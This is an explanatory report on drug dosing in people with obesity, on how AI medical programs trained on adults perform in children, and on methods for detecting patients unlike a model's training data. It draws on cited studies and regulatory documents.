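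ASCO kept this advice in 2021 and extended it to immunotherapy and targeted drugs. *Appropriate Systemic Therapy Dosing for Obese Adult Patients With Cancer* (Griggs, Bohlke and colleagues, 2021) based the update on 60 newer studies, most of them retrospective. In its 2021 summary of the recommendations, ASCO rated the evidence for full chemotherapy doses as low quality and the recommendation as moderate in strength, a much more cautious judgment than "unfounded".

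Some studies since 2012 have found that full doses are more toxic. GAIN, a trial of unusually intensive chemotherapy for breast cancer, included 555 patients with obesity, and 31% of them received doses based on their actual surface area. Bouleftour and colleagues report that this group had more side effects, especially severe effects on the blood. Because the treatment was so intensive, doses may already have been close to the limit patients could tolerate.

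*Influence of body mass index on survival* reports that doctors in a lymphoma trial capped the dose for 46.6% of patients with obesity, although the protocol did not call for it. Among the 291 patients with overweight or obesity, severe falls in white blood cells occurred in 41% of those with capped doses and 55% of the others. Survival did not differ significantly, but the confidence interval for the ratio of death rates ran from 0.32 to 1.29, so a large difference remains possible.

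Bouleftour and colleagues studied 130 people with early breast cancer whose body surface area exceeded 2.0 m², and found no clear evidence that capping doses changed side effects or the cancer's progression. The study had little chance of finding a difference, because the patients' average surface area was only 2.07 m² and the cap made little difference to most doses. Among patients whose doctors capped any doses, the median shortfall was 2.5%. The result is reassuring for a woman just above the limit, but it does not apply to one who would lose a quarter of her dose.

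Lower doses also can't fully explain why people with obesity tend to do worse after breast cancer. The ASCO Post's *BMI Is an Independent Prognostic Factor in Patients With Node-Positive Breast Cancer* reports that women with a higher BMI had worse survival in CALGB 9741, a trial in which every patient received doses based on actual weight. Particular drugs may be part of the reason. The ASCO Post also reports an analysis of BIG 2-98, a trial that compared chemotherapy with and without docetaxel. Patients with obesity did worse than patients with overweight only if they received docetaxel. Total clearance of docetaxel is similar in people with and without obesity, so a larger dose may not help.

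In all the studies that compared capped and uncapped doses, doctors chose whose doses to cap, and they may have chosen patients who seemed frailer, so we can't tell from these studies how much capping reduces survival. Full doses still seem the better default when a cure is possible. An overdose usually shows up in blood counts within weeks, and the doctor can then lower the next dose, but an underdose may not become apparent until the cancer returns years later.

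### Emergency contraception

The emergency contraceptive levonorgestrel, sold in the United States as Plan B, comes as one fixed dose without a prescription, so nobody adjusts it to the woman's size. Apovian and colleagues cite an analysis by Glasier and colleagues in which women with obesity had 4.4 times the odds of pregnancy after taking it (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 9.4), compared with women whose BMI was below 25. If 1.5 in 100 women in the lighter group became pregnant, that would mean about 6 in 100 in the heavier group. The risk also rose with ulipristal, another emergency contraceptive, but less, to about 2.6 times.

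Women with obesity had lower concentrations of levonorgestrel in their blood, and doubling the dose brought them to about the level of other women. But in a second trial, in women with a BMI over 30 who weighed more than 80 kg, the double dose was no better than a single dose at preventing ovulation. Either low exposure was not the main problem, or the drug's effect had already reached its limit at the lower concentration. Without the second trial, doctors might reasonably have recommended the double dose based on blood levels alone.

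Regulators disagreed about whether to warn women. In 2013 the European label of one brand, Norlevo, gained a warning that the drug was less effective in women weighing 75 kg or more and did not work above 80 kg. The European Medicines Agency reviewed further trials in 2014, judged the evidence too limited and inconsistent to support the warning, and recommended removing it. The FDA also considered the data too limited and conflicting to change US labels. Few women became pregnant in any one trial, so the estimates could change considerably depending on which trials the reviewers included.

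The regulators also had to weigh the harm of a mistaken warning, which could lead a woman to take nothing if she had no alternative. Apovian and colleagues recommend that women over 70 kg use another method, such as ulipristal. That advice applies to many women without obesity. A woman who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 70 kg has a BMI of 23. A label could describe the uncertain evidence and name the alternatives without stating that levonorgestrel fails above a particular weight.

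### What trials and labels leave out

US law requires companies to study many new drugs in children but has no similar general requirement for people with obesity, who make up about 40% of US adults. Early trials usually enrol healthy volunteers within a set BMI range. *Inclusion of Obese Participants in Drug Development* (Shen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, explains that later trials may also include few people with obesity, because of worries about their other illnesses or difficulty in recruiting them. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer similar patients. In a statement from the Obesity Action Coalition, a US patient group, the president-elect of the Obesity Society argues that drugs perform more predictably in a narrower group, which improves the odds of approval.

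Shen and colleagues searched FDA's database for drug labels that contained the words "obese", "overweight" or "BMI". They found 97, of which 14 gave dosing advice based on BMI. Seven of these were for drugs that treat obesity or cause weight loss, which companies had little choice but to test in people with excess weight. The search excluded labels without any of these words, so the share of all US labels with such advice must be far below 14%.

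Sometimes the research exists but has not reached the label. The US label for posaconazole, an antifungal drug, includes a warning that patients over 120 kg may have lower exposure to the drug, but its only advice is to watch them closely for infections. Researchers have since used a model to show that patients over 140 kg need 400 mg a day by drip to treat an infection, instead of the usual 300 mg. Posaconazole also blocks CYP3A enzymes, and in people with obesity this effect can last for weeks after the last dose. A patient who returns too soon to a normal dose of a drug that these enzymes clear could be poisoned. In *Update Drug Labels with Info for Larger People*, Apovian and Kyle (2025) called on the manufacturer, Merck, to add the known data, and on FDA to require it if Merck refused.

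Regulators have so far offered advice and asked questions. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) released a draft paper on obesity in 2018 and adopted the final version in December 2023. The paper particularly recommends studying people with obesity when they make up an unusually large share of the patients, when weight strongly affects exposure or determines the dose, or when the gap between useful and toxic doses is narrow. It also covers drugs that patients inject under the skin or absorb through it, and drugs whose properties suggest that obesity will matter. *Overdue EMA reflection paper on drug dosing in obesity* (McIntyre, 2024) criticised the EMA paper for giving companies little practical guidance.

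In December 2025, FDA issued guidance on widening access to clinical trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that the guidance covers other patient characteristics as well as age, sex, race and ethnicity. A month earlier, the Obesity Action Coalition had urged FDA and drug companies to close the gaps in testing and labelling.

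On 1 May 2026, FDA addressed obesity directly in a notice, *Obesity and Drug Dosing*. It acknowledged that companies do not consistently assess the effects of obesity in trials and that drug labels often lack this information. It gave the public 60 days to comment on whether BMI is an adequate measure, which drugs need particular attention and when in development companies should study the question. The notice does not require companies to do anything. FDA is further along with liver disease, for which it has drafted advice on how to design trials, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on assessing impact of hepatic impairment on drug PK/PD*.

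Requiring a separate trial for every drug would waste effort. Zhang and colleagues list 10 of 37 drugs for which studies found no significant effect of obesity, and even a real change in exposure may not matter. Shen and colleagues give the example of vilaprisan, an experimental drug for fibroids in the womb. Early trials showed that obesity's effect on exposure had little clinical importance, so the company could use one dose for everyone in its final trials. It could do this only because it had measured exposure. Including some people with severe obesity in early trials would cost much less than a separate efficacy trial and would identify the drugs that need more study.

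### Correcting the dose with measured levels

For some drugs, doctors can measure the concentration in a patient's blood and correct a first dose that was wrong. If clearance does not change with concentration, the correction is simple:

new dose rate = current dose rate × target concentration ÷ measured concentration

This is useful with tacrolimus, which prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Too much damages the kidneys, and with too little the patient can lose the organ. Labels recommend a starting dose based on total weight. At, say, 0.1 mg per kilogram a day, the 150 kg woman would start on 15 mg, whereas a dose based on her ideal weight would be 5.7 mg. If her blood level on 15 mg settles at twice the target, her doctor can halve the dose to 7.5 mg without knowing which formula is right.

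Doctors can also use the corrected doses to choose a better starting dose for the next patient. Apovian and colleagues describe retrospective studies of kidney transplant patients whose doctors had adjusted tacrolimus according to blood levels. In the first two weeks, patients with a BMI over 35 needed less per kilogram than those with a BMI under 25, and a similar difference remained six months after the transplant. In one study, the doses patients eventually needed matched ideal weight more closely than total or adjusted weight. Hospitals could learn this from routine records, without a new trial, because staff had recorded both the doses and the blood levels.

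A drug's blood level can mislead a doctor who measures it too early. According to Apovian and colleagues, the active breakdown product of the sedative diazepam has an average half-life of 256 hours in people with obesity and 69 hours in others. It therefore takes about six to eight weeks to reach a steady level in people with obesity and about two weeks in others. A doctor who tests a patient with obesity after two weeks could conclude that the patient needs a higher dose when the level is still rising.

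Monitoring also comes too late for drugs that people take once, such as emergency contraception or the injection that starts an anaesthetic. And a blood test may miss a low concentration in the tissue where the drug is needed. Surgeons give the antibiotic cefazolin to prevent wound infections, which often begin in the fat under the skin. During keyhole surgery, patients with obesity had lower concentrations of cefazolin in the fluid of that fat than other patients. Apovian and colleagues cite evidence that higher doses, up to 2 g every four to six hours, reduced treatment failures in people with obesity.

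## AI systems trained on adults and used on children, 2015 to 2026

Developers train most medical AI on data from adults, who account for most scans and sales. About three-quarters of the AI devices on the US market are for radiology, so most of the evidence about children comes from programs that read medical images.

### How few children the data include

In April 2026, Stanley Hua of the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and colleagues published a review in Nature Health of 203 public collections of medical images that researchers use to build AI. AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets* reports that a third of the collections lacked patients' ages. The 135 with usable ages covered 512,608 patients, of whom 6,026 (1.2%) were children.

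Children receive about 4% of imaging examinations in the US, which is a fairer comparison than their share of the population. By that measure, the collections contain about a third as many children as they should. Another 15,000 children would bring the share to 4%, but a program also needs enough examples of each age, disease and type of scan. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports 6 adult images for every child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. The gap is probably smallest in ultrasound because doctors prefer it for children, as it uses no radiation.

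The children's images also come from very few sources. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, found that one collection of heart scans supplied all the children's ultrasound images. A collection on brain injury in newborns supplied 77% of the children's MRI images. The images in the study therefore included no ultrasound scans of children's kidneys that could be used to train a program.

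Researchers often merge old collections into new ones and leave out the patients' ages. Erdman and colleagues found 16 collections that reused earlier data, and eight of them omitted ages that the original data had included. The developers of MedSAM, a general program for outlining organs and tumours, combined 26 public collections covering 8,508 patients, of whom an estimated 14 were children.

These counts leave out collections that require permission to use, including most of the children's cancer scans in one large archive. Companies can also train on private hospital records. Commercial products may therefore have been trained on data from more children than the public collections suggest, though their makers rarely disclose how many.

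### The heart-size experiment

Hua, Erdman and colleagues also tested how a program trained on adults reads children's X-rays. They trained four copies of one image classifier to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, each on a different collection of chest X-rays: one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. The patients were mostly adults. Two collections included some children, but almost no infants.

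Each classifier produces a probability that the heart is enlarged, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off above which it would raise an alarm. They used separate X-rays from the same collections to find the cut-off that gave the highest value of

sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The researchers then ran the classifiers on healthy adults and healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam. Since everyone was healthy, anyone the classifiers flagged was a false positive.

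False alarms became more common the younger the child was, whichever dataset the classifier was trained on, but showed no consistent pattern by age among adults. After the researchers put the four classifiers on a common scale, the correlation between a child's age and the rate of false alarms was −0.93. This correlation measures how consistently the rate fell with age, not how high it was. In the published version, children under two had the most false alarms.

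One possible explanation was image quality, because radiographers use less radiation for children, which reduces contrast. The researchers adjusted the children's X-rays to match the contrast of the adults', but the false alarm rate remained high for the youngest children.

The more likely cause is anatomy. A young child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's does, so radiologists accept a higher ratio of heart width to chest width in children. As with warfarin, the same measurement means something different in a child. Suppose the limit is 0.50 for adults and 0.60 for infants. A ratio of 0.55 is then normal for an infant, but a classifier that has learned the adult limit will flag it. Changing the contrast doesn't help because the ratio stays the same.

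All the children came from one hospital, whose equipment or patients might have raised the number of false alarms. But that would not easily explain why the rate fell steadily with age. The experiment included no children with enlarged hearts, so it can't show how many cases the classifiers would have missed. A separate cut-off for each age might prevent many false alarms, but developers would need X-rays of young children to set it.

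*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study by Shin and colleagues in which a commercial chest X-ray program approved for adults was also less accurate in children. The manufacturer reported 97–99% accuracy in adults. On 2,273 children's X-rays the program was 87.5% accurate, and 81.5% of its errors were in children aged two or under. When Shin and colleagues excluded those children and ignored the program's findings on heart size, accuracy rose to 96.9%.

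### How performance changes with age

Laborie and colleagues found 20 studies that had applied AI built for adults to children's scans without modifying it. All but two reported worse performance in children, and the youngest usually fared worst. In one of the studies, Candemir and colleagues used a program to outline the lungs on chest X-rays, then adapted it to the shape of children's lungs. The scores measure how closely the program's outline overlaps with the correct one:

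| Age | Adult program | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 36.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 to 10 | 83.2% | 92.5% |
| 11 to 17 | 93.8% | 94.5% |

The adult program scored 95.4% in adults, so it did almost as well in adolescents. Rajaraman and colleagues also found that, in children aged two and over, lung-outlining models trained on adults did about as well as models trained on children. Training on children's images clearly helped only in children under two, although the test included just 11 of them. Predictions of drug clearance from adult data are also least accurate in the first two years of life.

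For some other tasks, age is a poor guide to how well a program will work. Salman and colleagues tested a commercial program for detecting lung nodules, which are small growths, in patients aged 12 to 18. It detected 39% of them at best, compared with 68–100% in studies of adults. Much of this gap was due to the size of the nodules. When the researchers counted only nodules large enough to fall within the software's stated limits, it detected up to 68%.

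Hardie and colleagues tested two nodule-detection programs on adults and children. An older program based on hand-designed features found 83.9% of nodules in adults and 68.4% in children. A newer deep-learning program found 95.5% in adults but only 53.1% in children, whose nodules were on average about half as wide. A children's hospital choosing by the adult results would have picked the program that found fewer nodules in children.

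Changing the cut-off can help a little. When Shin and colleagues lowered it for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from 15% to 11%, the program detected 60% of cases in children aged two or under instead of 50%. Adding children to the training data can help much more. Kumar and colleagues tested a model that outlines organs on CT scans. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the version trained only on adults scored between 0.07 and 0.65 in children up to age two, depending on the organ. A version trained on both adults and children scored at least 0.79 for every organ and age group, and did about as well in adults as the adult-only version.

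Some hospitals use AI to decide which scans radiologists read first. In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned that programs trained on adults could move urgent scans of children down the queue. Such an error can affect a child's care even if a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

The studies in the review vary in quality. All used existing records, half of the groups of children came from a single hospital, and many of the adult figures came from other studies with different patients. So the size of any one drop in performance is uncertain, but the repeated failures in children under two are harder to dismiss. The studies grouped patients by age and not by weight, so they don't show how well the same programs work in people with obesity.

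### Two thyroid programs

One frequently cited failure is a program that judges from ultrasound whether a lump in the thyroid is cancer. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* reports that its specificity in paediatric patients was only 36%, so it raised a false alarm for nearly two-thirds of the harmless lumps. The figure comes from *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2023), which compared the program with three radiologists in 139 patients. The radiologists judged each lump in two ways, first by their overall impression and then with a standard scoring system. Of the lumps, 56 were cancers and 83 were harmless, so the percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

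| Method | Cancers found, of 56 | False alarms, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| AI program | 49 | 53 |
| Radiologists' overall impression, on average | 33 | 17 |
| Radiologists using the scoring system, on average | 48 | 41 |

The program raised three times as many false alarms as radiologists judging by overall impression, but it missed only 7 cancers, compared with their 23 or so. Which is better depends on how much harm an unnecessary biopsy does compared with a delayed diagnosis. The stronger argument against the program is that the scoring system found almost as many cancers with fewer false alarms.

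These results also provide little evidence about young children. The patients were up to 21 years old, and half were at least 17.5. In adults, the program's sensitivity was about the same and its specificity was 52%. That estimate came from only 99 lumps, so the true drop in specificity could be larger or smaller than 16 points.

A second thyroid program transferred well. Ha and colleagues tested AI-Thyroid, also trained on adults, in 128 patients with an average age of 15.5, according to Laborie and colleagues. Given a random cancer and a random harmless lump, the program scored the cancer higher 91–93% of the time, compared with 92–94% in adults. Its specificity in the young patients was 80–92%. The two programs performed differently on the same organ in patients of similar age, so a hospital can't judge whether one program will work in teenagers by how another performed.

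### Language models and children's doses

Doctors and parents can also ask a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, about a child's illness or drug dose. Unlike an image classifier's training data, that text probably includes a lot of writing about children, but it can't include results from studies that nobody has done.

Language models have been good at dose arithmetic since at least 2024. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine calculations to three models and 101 pediatric nurses. In one calculation, a 10 kg child needed 10 mg per kilogram of a painkiller from a bottle containing 1.25 g in 5 ml, so the answer was 0.4 ml. GPT-4o and Claude got all nine right, the nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, got six right. Llama's errors all made the dose too low. The questions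 supplied the prescribed dose, so the test did not show whether a model could choose one.

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six programs a much harder task, recommending antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure: a woman of 25, a boy of 11 and a girl of 2. Both children were on continuous dialysis, which removes some of the drug along with waste. Doctors have little evidence for dosing such patients, so the researchers, who included kidney specialists and pharmacists, first agreed on suitable doses from the literature. Six investigators then each put all three cases to every program, and each repeated the cases three times with one program to see how much its answers changed.

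| Program | Agreement with the specialists | Average spread in daily dose when repeated | Answers that acknowledged uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude | 69% | 108% | 100% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 69% | 126% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 263% | 33% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 469% | 0% |
| Google Gemini | 28% | 248% | 33% |

The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest dose, as a percentage of the lowest. In the worst case it reached 1,000%, so the highest dose was eleven times the lowest for the same patient. Claude acknowledged uncertainty every time, which is honest but doesn't help a doctor tell its good answers from its bad ones. Nearly all the answers included advice to measure the drug's level in the blood, which could catch a wrong dose later.

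Some wrong answers contained convincing calculations. For the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, Claude once correctly calculated how much blood the dialysis machine would clear of the drug, but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the specialists' range came to 800 to 1,200 mg. It also made an error converting the daily dose to an hourly one. Hambrick and colleagues warn that such an answer may be more dangerous than no answer, because the equations make it look reliable.

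OpenEvidence, which is designed for doctors, cited relevant sources in every answer and came closest to the specialists. This suggests that finding the right study matters more here than doing the arithmetic, although one comparison of six products can't establish that. The published averages combine the adult with the two children, so they don't show whether the programs did worse with children. The researchers used mostly free versions from July to September 2025, and newer models may do much better.

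Diagnosis tests have a similar limitation. *Can Large Language Models Function as Qualified Pediatricians?* (2025), from Shanghai Children's Hospital, found that the best model answered over 90% of licensing-level questions correctly. Performance fell by 15% as the tasks became more complex, and most models had trouble adjusting when a patient's condition changed. The highest average score for reasoning through cases was 0.58, which is hard to interpret without paediatricians' scores on the same cases. The test also included only children's cases, so it can't show whether models handle adult cases better.

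### What device labels reveal about age

The FDA authorises many medical AI programs as devices. In principle, a doctor can check a device's "indications for use", which state its purpose and the patients it is meant for. *An FDA Guide on Indications for Use and Device Reporting* (2023), written by FDA staff and radiologists, explains how to find the indications and the test results behind them, and how to report a device that performs badly.

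In practice, most of these statements don't mention age. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, read the statements for 948 AI devices that FDA had listed by 2024:

| Patients named in the statement | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specific ages between 0 and 17, with or without adults | 42 | 4.4% |
| All ages, or adults and children in general | 102 | 10.8% |
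| Adults only | 237 | 25.0% |
| Fetuses | 2 | 0.2% |
| No mention of age | 565 | 59.6% |

The first device with specific ages for children reached the market in 2015. Only five devices were exclusively for children, the first of which reached the market in 2020. Six statements used body measurements, such as a minimum weight or height, with an age or in place of one.

Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 149 devices for children out of 876 (17%), far more than Zapotoczny and colleagues did. The counts differ mainly because Brewster's team included any device with an explicit approval for people under 18, whereas Zapotoczny's team put general terms such as "all ages" in a separate group. Zapotoczny's two groups add up to 144 devices, almost the same as Brewster's count.

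The two studies also disagree about how many devices specify no age. Brewster and colleagues found 50%, while Zapotoczny and colleagues later found 60%. The first study used FDA's approval documents and the second relied on the statement of intended use, so some devices in the second may specify adults elsewhere in their paperwork.

The smaller count is more useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a device suits a two-year-old. None of the 102 devices for patients in general listed a registered clinical trial, so Zapotoczny and colleagues could not check whether anyone had tested them on children. Even an explicit approval for children often comes with little public evidence. Of Brewster's 149 devices, 28 had documents showing that the test data included children. Another 22 had been tested only on adults, and the documents for the remaining 99 did not make clear whether the test data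 included children.

Reports of performance by age are even rarer. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and found reports of a bias assessment for 60 of them. The assessment covered age for only 37, about 5% of all the devices.

If a device's statement gives no ages, a doctor can't be sure whether using it on a child is off-label. The old drug disclaimers were more informative, because they at least showed doctors that a company lacked studies in children.

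### What the law requires

US rules allow this. Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* that drug labels must include information about children, but the labeling rules for devices don't require an age at all. The FDA expects companies to validate AI devices, but Brewster and colleagues note that companies don't have to disclose whether the tests included children.

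FDA also defines childhood differently for devices, as any age under 22. A device for people aged 18 and over can therefore count as paediatric. Of the 116 AI devices whose stated ages included anyone under 22, 74 were for patients aged 18 or over. Since 2007, FDA has had to report to Congress each year on devices approved for children, but these reports focus on the highest-risk devices. Only four of the 952 AI devices on FDA's list went through the approval route for such devices. Nearly all the others used a faster route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

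FDA has tried to fill part of this gap with draft guidance, issued in January 2025, which recommends that companies report how an AI device performs in different subgroups, including by age. Companies don't have to follow it. Language models mostly fall outside the system. Zapotoczny and colleagues reported in March 2026 that FDA had not authorised any device based on a language model, so a doctor who consults a chatbot about a dose has no indications for use to check.

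The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most AI medical devices that need an outside safety assessment as high-risk. Their makers must use data with statistical properties that suit the people the device is intended for. Where appropriate, the instructions must include the device's performance for specific groups of those people. Makers must also consider whether the device is likely to harm people under 18.

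These duties depend heavily on the intended use. A company that sells a program only for adults may not have to report its accuracy in children. It must still consider risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital using the program on a teenager. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

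### Whether to copy the paediatric drug laws

Several doctors have proposed regulating AI devices more like drugs. Health Imaging's *Radiologists want ‘immediate’ action to ensure AI is safe* reports that Marla Sammer, a radiologist at Texas Children's Hospital, and colleagues asked Congress to follow the example of the 2002 law that rewards drug studies in children and the 2003 law that requires them. At a minimum, they wanted public documents to state the ages each device is intended for. Zapotoczny and colleagues also cite the two laws as a model.

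The case for copying the pediatric drug laws is that makers of AI devices face similar incentives. In Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven’t been tested in children*, Florence Bourgeois, one of Brewster's co-authors, points to the small number of sick children and the extra cost of studying them. But the main reward for drug companies that test in children, six more months without generic competition, has no obvious equivalent for most software. Congress would need to offer something else, such as grants or lower fees.

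A requirement that companies declare whether a product is for children would be easier to copy, but R. Brandon Hunter of Baylor College of Medicine and two colleagues warn that it could backfire. Craven (2026), in *Study*, quotes their commentary on the 2026 count of devices. If testing on children remains expensive, the cheapest way to comply is to print "not indicated for pediatric use", and companies that now overlook children would then openly exclude them.

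Hunter and colleagues argue that companies already face a penalty for including children, because the FDA took a median of 162 days to review devices with specific ages for children and 134 days for most others. But the difference may be partly because fewer of the children's devices were for radiology, where reviews are usually quicker. A month's delay also seems unlikely to deter a company by itself, and the cost of collecting enough scans from young children is probably a bigger obstacle.

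The prediction about labels is plausible, and a third of the devices in Brewster's count were already explicitly for adults only. Whether more exclusions would harm children depends on how doctors respond. A doctor who learns that nobody has tested a program on infants may rightly stop using it on them. But excluding all children could keep teenagers from a program that works well for them, as AI-Thyroid appears to.

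A more precise label could avoid some of this harm. Labels such as "not tested under age 12" and "too many false alarms under age 2" both advise against use in a one-year-old, for different reasons, without ruling out use in a 15-year-old. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* recommends an explicit age range and evidence of performance in children. Stating whether the existing test data included children would cost a company very little, since it already has the data. Reporting accuracy at each age would cost more if the company had to find new patients.

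Hunter and colleagues want any labelling rule to come with help for companies, including simpler validation, smaller studies, the use of routine hospital records and financial incentives. Routine records can supply a lot of data even for the youngest patients. Researchers on the NeoCLIP project assembled more than 20,000 chest X-rays of newborns, with matching clinical notes, from 16 years of care.

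Zapotoczny and colleagues also suggest using FDA's existing system for planned updates, in which a company gets advance permission to change its AI in specified ways. A company could first sell a program for adults, then collect children's scans and add age groups as it met the agreed standard for each. But drug companies have often finished promised studies in children years late, so FDA would need to set deadlines and enforce them. The label could warn doctors not to rely on the program for infants until the company had met the standard for that age group.

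## How a system can detect and flag people unlike its training data

A program trained only on adults will usually produce a prediction for an infant as quickly, and in the same format, as for an adult. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." To change this, developers must detect out-of-distribution cases, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and give doctors a warning they will act on.

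### What models return outside their data

The kidneys remove the drug in the earlier scaling example, and a 70 kg adult clears it at 10 litres an hour. Suppose a developer has measurements only from adults between 50 and 100 kg, and fits three models that predict clearance from weight.

The first is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the adults into weight bands and returns the average clearance in the matching band. A 10 kg child falls into every tree's lightest band, so the forest returns about 8 litres an hour, the value for an adult of just over 50 kg. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that a forest cannot predict a value outside the range in its training data, because it only averages those values.

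The second model is a neural network. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a simple and common kind, whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. The networks' predictions became straight lines almost immediately outside the training range, so they failed on relations that keep curving, such as squares and square roots. Xu and colleagues proved that predictions become straight lines in very wide networks with two layers, and experiments with other sizes gave the same result. If the network in our example continues the slope it learned from the lightest adults, it predicts a clearance of 3.1 litres an hour for the child.

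The third model is the power law, which keeps curving downwards. The table gives all three predictions in litres an hour, with the full formula, including kidney maturation, for comparison:

| Patient | Random forest | Neural network | Power law | Power law with maturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 70 kg | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-year-old, 10 kg | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Term newborn, 3.5 kg | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

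If the last column is right, a dose based on the forest would give the one-year-old almost four times the intended exposure, and the newborn about 20 times. More tests on adults would not reveal the problem. Between 50 and 100 kg, a straight line can stay within about 1% of the power law, so all three models would look equally good. The power law does better in children because pharmacologists chose its shape using knowledge from outside the adult data.

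Developers can give a neural network some of that knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate better when the developer builds the right curve into the inputs or the structure, leaving only a linear relation to learn. Here, the developer could use the logarithms of weight and clearance, because a power law becomes a straight line on that scale. But in the experiments, networks extrapolated even linear relations poorly when one input never varied during training. Kidney maturity hardly varies among adults, so no amount of adult data can teach a network how immature kidneys affect clearance.

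### Declared ranges

The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar patient is to compare recorded traits with declared ranges, such as ages 18 to 70 and weights of 50 to 100 kg. This takes almost no computation, and the program can show the doctor exactly why it raised a flag. The check would catch both children in the table.

This check would miss unusual combinations of traits. A person who is 1.50 m tall and weighs 100 kg has a BMI of 44, but could be within the range for both height and weight in a trial that enrolled nobody with obesity. The check also fails if the program never receives the relevant trait, as with the classifiers in the heart-size experiment, which received an X-ray but not the person's age.

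Hospitals also set ranges for the doses that doctors order. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* describes a system whose dose-range alerts caught 54% of dosing errors, or 60% after the hospital customised the ranges. The alerts probably missed the rest in part because a dose that is wrong for one patient can be normal for another.

### Applicability domains

Chemists who use a molecule's structure to predict whether it is toxic face the same problem. They call the region where a model has enough supporting data its applicability domain, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes principles for defining it. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes free software that offers 11 ways to calculate this domain.

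A bounding box is a set of declared ranges, one for each input. A convex hull fits more tightly, like a sheet stretched around the training cases, so it can exclude the short, heavy person whom the box lets in. Another method, leverage, measures how far a case lies from the average, relative to the spread of the training data. For a single input and n training cases, it is:

leverage = 1 ÷ n + (new value − average)² ÷ sum of (training value − average)²

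Suppose the training data are 100 adults with an average weight of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 12 kg. An adult of 50 or 100 kg has a leverage of about 0.05, and a 10 kg child has 0.30. A common rule flags any case with more than three times the average leverage, here 0.06, so it flags the child but neither adult.

Bounding boxes, convex hulls and leverage can all miss a gap in the middle of the training data. If a model learned from newborns and adults, a five-year-old would lie between the two groups and could go unflagged. Measuring the child's distance to the nearest few training cases would reveal the gap.

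The results also depend heavily on the cut-off. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) examined 18,992 candidate molecules that a model had given a probability above 99%. Of these, 93% were inside the domain at the cut-off derived from the training data, but only 56% were at the strictest of the three cut-offs tested. A model can therefore be very confident about a case that has little support in its training data, and developers can make the problem look large or small by changing the cut-off.

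Distance also doesn't show why the data are missing. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) points out that two molecules can have the same distance and uncertainty scores even though one comes from a region nobody has explored and the other from a region chemists have repeatedly abandoned after signs of harm. The old drug disclaimers left doctors similarly unsure why data were missing.

### Distance in feature space and disagreement between models

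These checks are easy to apply to weight and height but much harder to apply to the pixels of an X-ray. For images, developers usually compare features, the numbers that a neural network calculates from the image just before it produces an answer. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the list of features for a new case, μ is the training average and Σ records how the features vary together, then:

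distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. By weight alone, the 10 kg child is 5.4 standard deviations from the average adult. Detectors for classifiers typically calculate the distance to each class, such as "normal" and "enlarged", and keep the smallest distance.

*Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* suggests showing doctors a patient's distance from the training data alongside the range of distances within that data. A doctor could then see whether the patient is slightly unusual or far beyond anyone the model was trained on.

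Distance from the training data can be a useful guide to how wrong a prediction is likely to be. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found that predictions of how tightly a material's surface holds its electrons became less accurate as this distance grew. The model's estimates of its own error also became less reliable, so they were least useful for the materials it predicted worst.

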